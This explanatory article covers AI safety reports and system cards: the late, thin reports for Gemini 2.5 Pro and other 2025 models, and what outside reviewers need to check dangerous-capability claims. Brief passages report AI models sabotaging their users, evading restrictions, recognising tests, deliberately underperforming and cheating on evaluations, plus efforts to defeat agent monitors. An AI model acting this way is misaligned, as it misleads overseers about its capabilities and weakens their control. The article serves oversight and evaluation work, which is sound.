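# Can outside experts judge an AI model's risks from a thin safety report?

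## What is an AI safety report, and who checks it?

An AI safety report is a company's description of an AI model's risks, the tests it ran to measure them and the protections it applied. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, usually publish one with each major release. They do much of the testing internally before release, often on versions of the model that the public never uses. The report is the only account of that work that most people outside the company will see.

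Some reports run to a few pages and others to several hundred. The report for Claude Fable 5 had 319 pages, according to one reader's review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200. It starts with the risks Anthropic considers catastrophic: help with chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that sabotage the people relying on them, and AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Later chapters cover cyberattacks, harmful requests, the model's use as an agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself), and whether the model deceives people or works around its restrictions. Ordinary performance in coding, mathematics and professional work takes up about 40 pages, and the model's possible welfare takes up more than 25. The chemical and biological tests take up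 about 16, so a report's length is a poor measure of how much information it contains about danger.

### Kinds of document

Companies use several names for these documents, and the names do not always match the contents.

| Document | What it covers | When it appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model card or system card | One model (or a few close relatives): tests, risks, protections | With the release, sometimes later |
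| Technical report | How a model works and performs, sometimes with a chapter on safety | Around the release |
| Risk report | All of a company's models, and how much risk they pose overall | Periodically |
| Frontier safety framework | The company's rules: which dangerous capabilities it tests for, and what it does when it finds one | Before testing, with later revisions |

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages on a model's intended uses and its accuracy for different groups of people. The proposal followed findings that face-recognition systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. AI companies later used the name for the documents they issued with large language models, and added tests for dangerous capabilities. Several of them promised in 2023 to report such tests.

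Risk reports are newer than system cards. Anthropic added them to its rules in February 2026, according to its history of those rules (Anthropic, 2026). A system card discusses a single release, while in a risk report Anthropic argues how dangerous all its models are, given the protections around them. The August 2026 risk report covers the company's models and actions up to July 15. When Anthropic releases a model after that date, it explains in the system card how the model changes the last risk report's assessment, so a reader needs both documents to follow the argument. Anthropic redacts some details from the risk reports it publishes, such as training methods and the organizations it works with, and aims to have outsiders review the reports.

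A company's frontier safety framework sets out which test results would matter. It describes no particular model, so it is not a safety report, but a safety report is hard to read without it. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. By December 2025 twelve companies had one. The research nonprofit METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include some protections for released models. Nine set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability that call for stronger protections, and nine state conditions under which the company would stop a release. Only seven include a commitment to tests that bring out the model's full ability.

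Companies write their own safety frameworks and can change them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July 2026, and the May version changed the threshold for help with new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. To check a safety report against the framework, a reader has to find out which version was in force.

### From a test to a release decision

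A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two long virology tasks in which the model has to work out, from beginning to end, how someone would acquire a dangerous virus. Anthropic counts any score above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87.

The threshold in Anthropic's framework, by contrast, is not a number. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. No virology score can settle whether a model meets that description, so Anthropic weighed the score with other evidence. On a set of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. In another test, the model had to design DNA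 fragments that would get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order, and it met every criterion for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic doubts that it can learn much from this test about what would work in a laboratory, and plans to drop it. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time.

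Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and treated this one as though it does. It then released the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has filters that block dangerous requests in biology and some other fields. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser filters, for people and organizations Anthropic has vetted. The company also guards against theft of the model and rewards people who report ways around the filters. It judges that the remaining risk of catastrophe from known types of weapon is low but not negligible.

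So the scores informed the decision but didn't settle it. Somebody had to judge what 0.87 on a virology task implies about what a person with a science degree and bad intentions could do with the model's help. Once the company assumes the model has the dangerous ability, the case for release rests on the filters. Anthropic writes that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching protections are already in place. That is a reasonable way to save effort, but readers then need evidence that the protections work, which a test of the model's virology knowledge cannot provide.

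### What companies promised to publish

The best-known early promise to publish safety reports dates from July 2023, when several companies, including Google, agreed to voluntary commitments with the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records their promise to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations, with those for dangerous capabilities included "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". They should also cover significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

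The promise covers only models "within scope", meaning those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier are GPT-4 and other models of 2023. If "current" means the summer of 2023, the promise covers nearly every flagship model released since. If it means the day of release, a model that only matches its rivals is not covered. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released without a model card, was almost certainly in scope.

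In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, followed with a voluntary code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It calls for "transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases", whether or not the model is more advanced than its competitors. The reports should give details of the evaluations for safety, security, societal and human rights risks, along with the results of adversarial testing. They should be clear enough for the people who deploy and use the systems. Those readers want to know what a product is good for, and an expert checking a bioweapons test needs quite different information. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, has since helped the G7 set up a voluntary system for companies to report how they apply the code.

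The third set of promises came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. The text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits the companies to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their risk assessments, thresholds and protections. They may withhold details that would increase the danger, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share those details, where appropriate, with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. They also promise to explain how outsiders, if any, take part in assessing the risks.

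Under the 2023 White House commitments, a company could leave out results that would be irresponsible to publish. The 2024 Seoul commitments also allowed it to withhold commercial secrets, and the company itself weighs these concerns against the benefits of publishing. None of the three texts sets a minimum length, a deadline in days or a penalty, so a company that published six pages three weeks after a release could argue that it had kept its commitments. California and the European Union have since put some reporting duties into law.

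### Where an outsider can stand

How much an outsider can find out depends largely on what the company lets them see. Most people can read only the public report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) relied on public reports alone. It compared each chemical and biological benchmark in three reports from spring 2025 with a checklist of details a reader would need.

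An outsider can also test the released model, often with just an ordinary account, but its protections will be switched on. Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without those protections, because a model that refuses to answer gets a low score regardless of what it knows. Someone who repeats the tests on the public model may well get a lower score, and will learn less about what the model could do for a person who got around the protections.

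Some reviewers see private evidence, such as unpublished test results, internal documents or an unredacted risk report. According to Reed and colleagues, several companies already share many details of their evaluations with certain outside organizations, including national AI safety institutes. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) recommend that when details would be dangerous to publish, the company show them to an independent body and include that body's statement in the public report. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, has the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers for risk reports.

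An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access close to an employee's. The evaluator can ask for documents that nobody thought to offer, talk to the staff who ran a test, or examine systems the company uses only internally. But the company decides whom to admit and on what terms, and the public has to take the evaluator's word for whatever the company keeps confidential.

### The main reviewers

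METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI systems and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It has also recently tried to defeat the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents. Like any evaluator of unreleased systems, METR depends on the companies for some of its access to models.

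The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a government body that tests AI models, some before release. It relied on companies to grant pre-release access voluntarily. Four major developers had agreed to do so, but three had yet to provide access as of April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

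Other groups rate the companies, mostly from public material. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University, scores developers on how much they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. For the AI Safety Index, a panel of experts convened by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades companies on their safety practices more broadly. STREAM, the checklist that McCaslin and colleagues wrote and Reed and colleagues applied, so far covers only one type of chemical and biological test.

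### Existence, checkability and truth

These ratings measure different things, and disputes about safety reports often mix up three questions: whether a report exists, whether a reader can check its claims, and whether its conclusion is true. Anyone can find out in a few minutes whether a company has published a report. To check its claims, a reader needs enough detail to retrace how the company got from a result to a judgement. STREAM, the checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, covers only whether a report gives that detail. It doesn't assess whether the tests were good or whether the company interpreted the results correctly, so a report could do well on the checklist and still rest on a weak test.

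A company that publishes nothing may also have a harmless model. Its silence isn't evidence of danger, but it gives everyone else no grounds for confidence. In the virology case, readers of Anthropic's report can see that 0.81 and 0.87 are above the 0.80 mark. Whether the risk is low depends on how closely those tasks resemble making a weapon, and on whether the filters would stop someone determined to make one.

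## What happened when safety reports came late, short or not at all?

In 2025 Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each released an important model whose safety report was late, short or missing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-documented case, because Google later published several longer versions of its report. Comparing the versions shows what information readers lacked in the meantime.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

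Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and called it "experimental". The company advertised that the model beat rivals on standard tests, but published no safety report. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune magazine that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn reported a week later that the spokesperson did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested it.

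| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 25 | 0 | Google releases the model without a safety report |
| April 16 | 22 | Google publishes a short model card with no dangerous capability results |
| April 28 | 34 | Google adds those results, and the card grows to 17 pages |
| May 6 | 42 | Google releases a new version of the model, and updates the card three days later |
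| June 17 | 84 | Google publishes a technical report with fuller results |
| August 29 | 157 | UK lawmakers publish a letter of complaint |

So 12 days passed between the first card and the dangerous capability results, and another 50 before the technical report.

The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), had six pages by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's. It compared the model's performance with that of five rivals on a dozen benchmarks. The safety results took up a table of five rows, all from automated tests, and each row gave only the change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the rate at which the model broke Google's content rules in text conversations fell by 3.6 percentage points, but a reader cannot tell whether it fell from 40% to 36.4% or from 4% to 0.4%. Google listed evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework among the tests it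 had run, but gave no results from them and promised a separate report "coming soon". The card mentioned no outside testers.

Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), the missing results suggested to him either that Google had not finished its safety tests before the release, and perhaps still hadn't, or that it had finished them but now had a policy of withholding the results until every Google user had the model. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the research institute IAPS, also commented on the report to the news site TechCrunch. According to IAPS's *Google’s latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say*, his comments reflected wider concern about how companies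 disclose risks and answer to the public.

Google's later documents don't settle Bankston's question. In the April card, Google had listed the framework evaluations among activities "held prior to release". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on May 9, no longer includes that phrase. In it, Google says that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 would stay below its capability thresholds, called critical capability levels. As a safety margin, Google sets an alert threshold well below each critical level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. On that reasoning, Google could release a new model before it had finished testing it for dangerous capabilities, but it is unclear whether it did so with Gemini 2.5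 Pro.

The new model did come closer to one of Google's critical levels, Cyber Uplift Level 1, which describes a model that cuts the cost of high-impact cyberattacks to a tenth or less. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below this level but had passed the alert threshold. On a new set of hacking challenges, the March version solved 11 of the 28 medium ones and 4 of the 12 hard ones, which were set at the level of an experienced professional. Google thought revised versions could reach the critical level within the next few months, so it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on protections. In biology, the model gave detailed and accurate answers but could not get a user through all the difficult steps toward a weapon. The public had been using the model for 34 days before any of these findings were available to read.

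### What the longer report added

The June technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covers the final version of the model and gives more detail about the tests. Google gave the model between 10 and 50 attempts at each hacking challenge, let it run commands and programs, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. The final version solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 4 for the earlier version.

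A more important addition concerns AI research. In the May card, Google wrote that the model was "still far from matching human performance" on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks. In June it reported that the model's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions. The model was still below the alert threshold, because Google had set that threshold above human performance. Google reasoned that such short tasks, which need little background, should be especially easy for AI systems. That may well be right, but someone who read in May that the model had not set off the alert could not have known that it could match human experts on the test without setting it off.

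Some of the numbers became harder to follow as the reports grew. The April card reported a 3.6-point improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro in text conversations. The May card reported a 7.0-point improvement for the same March version of the model, and the June report gave 0.9 points for the final version. Google had revised its tests and warned that the figures are not comparable, so a reader with all three documents can't tell whether the model became safer or less safe between March and June.

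The technical report also describes outside testing. Independent groups, which Google paid but did not name, tested the version released on May 6, six weeks after the public first got the model. They did not test the final version. Experts acting as attackers found the model's chemical and biological advice often accurate but too general to help them. The cybersecurity testers found it much more capable than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google summarizes these findings briefly in its own words and gives no scores.

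### The lawmakers' letter

On August 29, 2025, the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind. The press counted 60 signatories, and the letter's web page now lists 63. They include members of the UK Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, among them the former defence secretary Des Browne.

The letter accuses Google of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul summit in 2024. It objects that Google released the model without a safety report and followed up with only a "minimal" model card. It also objects that Google would not tell journalists whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. The signatories asked Google to:

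- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, and give the dates of their tests.

Google replied that it was keeping its promises. A spokesperson told TIME that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The company named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the other testers. But it also told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the March 25 release, without giving an exact date. UK AISI's testing therefore could not have influenced the decision to release the model in March.

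The letter leaves out the June technical report, so its account of what Google had published was two months out of date. Google had already released its dangerous capability results and a description of its outside testing. The complaint about government testers was stronger, because the Seoul promise to explain the role of outsiders includes governments. Google did not disclose that the UK institute had received the model until five months after the release, when it told a reporter. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* makes a similar distinction. It accuses Google of explicitly violating the promise to explain the role of governments, but of violating only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment, which asks companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

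### Was it only a preview?

Google first defended the lack of a safety report by calling the model "experimental". On April 3 Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that Google wanted to release it in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and would publish a model card when it launched the production version. This defence has some merit, because Google released at least three more versions by the middle of June and a detailed report on the first would soon have been out of date.

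But the release was broad. Days before Doshi spoke, Google had given the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions according to TIME. Users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers, could turn down or switch off the safety filters. Businesses were building on the model too. When Google announced the May version, Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, invited developers to start building with it and quoted a customer's praise. Google restricted preview users in some ways, but someone looking for help with a cyberattack would have had little reason to wait for the final version.

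Google also changed the model's label without changing the model. By April 16 it was calling the model a "preview", but the performance scores in that day's card come from the experimental version of March 25, and Google confirms in the May card that the two names refer to one model. So Google was able to publish a card on April 16 for a model it still considered unfinished, and it could probably have done so in March.

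A model that never leaves the experimental stage may never get a model card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to a note there, Google released only as an experimental model.

### Is it a frontier model?

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". That week it did publish a report for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which were better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

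The ranking was correct. In a table in Google's May card, where most scores come from the companies themselves, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and o3 scored 69.1%. On difficult science questions, the scores were 66.3% and 83.3%. But GPT-4.1 was better at coding than some of the models OpenAI already had on the market. The April card lists GPT-4.5 at 38.0% on the same software test and o3-mini at 49.3%. For users who wrote code with GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 was a considerable improvement, and it came with no safety report.

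How much this mattered depends on the risk. The o3 report covers some of the gap, because if o3 can't do something dangerous, GPT-4.1 probably can't either, as long as o3 is better at the skills involved. But the report can't show whether GPT-4.1 refuses dangerous requests or how easily people can trick it, since both depend on how OpenAI trained and protected that model. Kahn and Nolan also noted that OpenAI had found certain risks in GPT-4o, an earlier and weaker model, that fell below its threshold for withholding a model. Nobody outside the company could check whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold.

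Meta published a model card for Llama 4 in April 2025. It was about as brief and limited as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and safety researchers criticized it too, according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. People can download Llama 4 and run it on their own computers, so Meta cannot take it back if a later test finds a problem. A thin report at release is therefore worse for Llama 4 than for a model that runs only on the company's servers.

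xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025, but when the company published its safety report is unclear. TIME wrote on August 29 that xAI had yet to publish one, yet xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives August 20 as the date of its last update. Either TIME missed the card or xAI put it online days after that date. In both cases, people were using Grok 4 for weeks before they could read xAI's report on its risks.

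OpenAI also published a safety report late that year. It came 22 days after the February release of Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. The company said it had tested the tool rigorously. If so, the tests were done and only the report was late. Google said the same about Gemini 2.5 Pro in early April.

### What a late report can no longer change

A reviewer who reads a safety report before release can ask for another test, point out that a result contradicts the conclusion, or argue for stronger filters or a smaller group of first users. After release, the company can still tighten the filters or withdraw the model, but that means taking something away from customers and admitting a mistake. Google wrote that its outside testers helped it understand "if and where mitigations were needed" for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That information is more useful before hundreds of millions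 of people have access to the model.

Late reports still have some value for developers choosing a model and governments preparing for the next one. Google repeated some of its hacking tests on the May version because the March version had set off the alert. An outsider who read the April 28 card could have pressed for those repeat tests before May 6. But for 34 days, outsiders didn't know about the alert.

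Companies have a reason to publish later, because careful tests take time and a rushed report may be wrong. Google corrected its RE-Bench figures in the May update, less than two weeks after first publishing them. But that update came out three days after the new model, because Google repeated only some of the hacking tests and relied on the March results for biology, AI research and deception. A company could similarly publish a short report on release day, giving the results it has, listing the tests still running, and explaining why it is confident enough not to wait for them.

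People also disagree about which date to count from. In the April card, Google promised a technical report once the Gemini 2.5 series was "generally available", its term for a finished product. By that standard the June report was on time, although it came 84 days after the public got the model, so the lawmakers asked for a definition of deployment as well as a timeline.

A safety report published on the day of a model's release can still come too late, because companies use their models internally first and some of the risks start there. Google's critical level for accelerating AI research covers a model that "can or has been used to accelerate AI development". That work happens inside the company, and it can happen with a model that the public never sees. A model could also undermine human control while employees are using it on the company's own code. By release day, these dangers may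 have existed for months. Anthropic's periodic risk reports partly avoid the problem, because readers don't have to wait for a launch, but they still cover a period that has already passed.

### How companies report in 2026

Google now publishes more about its strongest models. It released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, published a model card the same day, and also published a separate report on dangerous capabilities. In that report, Google DeepMind explains how it worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step in several major cyberattacks and how much AI could reduce it. The first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card contained nothing comparable.

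Google's list of model cards for 2026 includes Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 19), Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 19) and Gemini 4 Argon (October 13). These dates are poor evidence of whether the cards were on time, because Google gives only the date of the latest update. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the list shows June 27, 2025, which is more than two months after the first card and three months after the model's release. Anyone who wants to check whether a card was late therefore has to save a copy on the day it appears.

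Several of the 2026 cards cover Flash models, Google's faster and cheaper line, and these can be hard to understand on their own. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the card for the July model, refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for known limitations and acceptable uses. Google had not yet had outsiders test any Flash model when it described its outside testing in June 2025. It has since released Flash versions 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8, so it matters whether that has changed.

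Google DeepMind (2025) also updated its framework in April 2026, adding "tracked capability levels" in some areas alongside the critical levels. This change came between the cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, so readers comparing them need to take it into account.

xAI has moved from a missing report to one with a fairly wide scope. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers malicious use and loss of control. It also describes the company's methods and results for tests on weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Meta, whose card for Llama 4 drew so much criticism, has published a Safety & Preparedness Report for its newer model Muse Spark. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares that report with documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The comparison includes no Chinese developer, although Chinese companies make some of the most capable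 models that anyone can download.

Fuller reports followed the criticism, but it is hard to know how much the criticism influenced them. Google added the missing Gemini 2.5 Pro results 11 days after Bankston's complaints appeared in Fortune, but it had already promised them in the card he was complaining about. That card came a week after Fortune's first article, but Google had told the magazine on April 2 that a report was coming. Google may simply have kept to its own schedule. The reports on Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Muse Spark came later, when the companies also had new legal duties in California and the European Union.

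## What does an outside reviewer need to know?

An outside reviewer needs enough information to follow a company's argument from its test scores to its decision to release the model. For a danger such as biological weapons, the argument usually goes roughly like this:

1. Some people want to cause a certain kind of harm, but lack the knowledge or skill.
2. A model above a certain level of ability, the capability threshold, would make up for what they lack.
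3. A particular test measures that ability reasonably well.
4. The testers got close to the best performance the model is capable of.
5. The model scored clearly below the level that would be worrying, so it is below the threshold.
6. Even if it is above the threshold, its protections would stop nearly everyone who tried to misuse it.
7. The risk that remains is small enough to accept.

A company can try to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, which requires steps 3 to 5. Or it can assume the model has the ability and rely on the protections in step 6, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1.

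### The harm and the threshold

A report should first describe who might misuse the model, and how. In a sample description from the STREAM checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to make one of the pathogens that the US government controls most strictly. The group's main obstacle is laboratory technique, so the reader can see why the company tests whether the model can troubleshoot experiments. Without such a description, the reader can't tell which of the model's failures are reassuring, because a model that can't design a new virus may still greatly help someone trying to grow a known one.

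The threshold sets how much help from the model would be too much, and it needs a point of comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework that sets the threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" for a non-expert. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. For this threshold, the right comparison is a person with a search engine and textbooks but no model. If a company writes only that its model gives "no significant uplift", the reader can't tell whether it made that comparison or compared the model with last year's.

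### The test

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone make a real weapon, so companies use substitutes. The closest substitute is an uplift study, in which researchers give one group the model and another only ordinary tools, then compare the results. But the participants aren't terrorists, and they may have to make something harmless instead of a pathogen. A study that lasts a few days also can't show what people would learn from a model over several months. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that current safety tests rarely measure uplift. Companies often rely instead on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that the model works through by itself.

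A benchmark score means little until the reader knows what the questions are like. One sample question, with the dangerous details blacked out, can show their difficulty better than a paragraph of description. The report should also give the number of questions and the answer format, because the format can hide differences between models. Reed and colleagues describe a virology test on which two OpenAI models tied at 59% when they had to pick one answer, but scored 44% and 35% when they had to find every correct answer.

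Readers also need to know how the company marked the answers. A strict answer key can make a capable model look weak, for instance by rejecting a correct answer in different units. An AI grader may favour answers from models of its own family.

### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide for outside testers by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science from nine countries and the European Union. It warns that poor elicitation can lead testers to misjudge a model badly. Usually the risk is underestimating what the model can do, but testers may overestimate it if they adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. The guide therefore suggests holding back 20%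 to 30% of the questions until the end.

Underestimating a dangerous ability is a worse mistake than overestimating it, because people outside the company will have months to find better prompts and tools. McCaslin and colleagues give a made-up example of how such improvements can raise a score. In it, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% when the testers add software that helps it organize its work, give it more time and computing power, and count the best of five answers.

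A report should state which version of the model the company tested, which protections were on, and what prompts, tools and limits the testers used. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability, that the testers didn't try very hard, or that the model refused to answer.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The International Network advises testers to report any sign of this in what the model writes, and warns that a model can recognize a test without writing anything about it. Cheating, such as finding the answers online, inflates a model's score.

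Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR decide that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of cheating. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the company's answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Readers of a public report can't ask such questions, so the company has to answer the obvious ones in the report.

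### The baseline, the score and the verdict

A baseline is the score that people or other models get on the same test as the model being assessed. If it comes from people, readers need to know how many took part, how qualified they were, how the company recruited them, how much time they had and what tools they could use. Experts who are tired or have no reason to try hard will score low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A company that recruits only outstanding specialists will get a high baseline, and its model will look safer.

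Some companies compare a new model only with earlier models. McCaslin and colleagues point out that this can hide a gradual increase in danger. If each model is slightly more capable than the last, no single release looks alarming, even when the newest model is far above the level that would have worried people at the start.

A score also depends on a limited number of questions, and the model might have done better or worse on a similar set. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, describes a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect on other questions of the same kind, runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 may be no better. For dangerous abilities, the best run matters as well as the average, because a single answer that explains a difficult step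 could be enough to do harm.

The company should also state which score would have changed its mind. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' sample texts, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skills, because people with only an undergraduate degree score 60% and real laboratory work is harder than the test. A score above 60% only means that the company has to test further, because passing such an easy test is poor evidence that the model is dangerous.

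The company should decide before the test what score would indicate danger, and record that threshold publicly or with a trusted outsider. If it decides afterwards, it can accept a low score as proof of safety and dismiss a high one as unrealistic. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She is mainly concerned about people losing control of AI, where the science is less mature than in biology, but a biological test has the same problem if the company doesn't set a threshold in advance.

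### The protections and the remaining risk

If a company relies on its protections, readers need to know what they are, who tried to get around them, for how long, and how often they succeeded. "We tested our filters thoroughly" could describe an afternoon's work or two months' work. Another sample text in STREAM describes an internal team that spends 240 hours over six weeks developing ways around the protections. A reader can compare that with the effort a determined attacker might make. The company can leave out the methods themselves, and ISED suggests giving the public a general description instead.

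The company then has to explain what could still go wrong and why it accepts that risk. How much risk remains is a separate question from whether the model has crossed a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. A reader given only the overall verdict would miss a disagreement like that.

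### An invented example

In an invented example, a company reports that its model correctly answered 20 of 50 questions about laboratory problems, or 40%. Experts scored 45% on the same test. The company concludes that the model is "below the expert baseline" and therefore safe to release.

The usual formula for a 95% interval gives:

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 50) = 0.40 ± 0.136

The interval runs from about 26% to 54%, and the experts' 45% is well inside it, so the model may be worse than the experts, as good, or better. The interval would have stayed below 45% only if the model had got 16 or fewer of the 50 questions right. If the model kept scoring 40%, the company would need about 370 questions to show that its true score was below 45%, even if the experts' score were exact.

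The company also doesn't disclose how it ran the test. If it gave the model one attempt at each question and no tools, a search tool or a few more attempts could well produce three more correct answers, which would raise the score to 46%, above the experts. If the safety filters were on, some of the 30 failures may have been refusals. If ten were, the model correctly answered half of the questions it tried.

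Suppose the baseline comes from only four experts, who scored 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. Their average is 45%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 66%. Without the top scorer, the baseline would have been 40%, the same as the model's score.

The company hasn't stated its threshold either. If it is worried about helping people with little training, experts are the wrong comparison. Suppose people with a science degree and a search engine score 20% on this test. The model then does twice as well as the people it might help, and could be very useful to them while remaining below expert level. If the company chose its comparison after seeing the result, it may have picked experts because the model scored lower than they did.

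The missing facts would fit in a few sentences. A reader who had them would see that the company's test was too small and too casually run to justify the release or to show that the model is dangerous.

### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to get facts like these into reports. They started from an earlier checklist by one of the team. The three lead authors each built on it separately, merged their drafts, and took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a late draft to score two recent reports, and the team clarified the criteria in response to their feedback. There are 28 criteria in six groups:

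| Group | Criteria | What the report should give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat, what a high or low score would show, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions, answer format, source of the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active protections, and methods used to bring out the model's abilities |
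| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores and how the company obtained them, or a reason for having none and another comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, time for review, and any disagreements |

For each criterion, a report gets half a point if it gives the "minimum" information, and a full point if it also gives all or most of what is required for "full credit". For a human baseline, for example, the minimum is the number of participants and their qualifications, and full credit also requires how the company recruited them. Any statement about how long staff had to consider the results before release meets the minimum, but full credit requires a rough figure, such as a number of days.

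No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders. A multiple-choice test without a human baseline has to meet 19. All the information must be in one document. A company that uses a published benchmark gets no credit for expert scores that appear only in the original paper.

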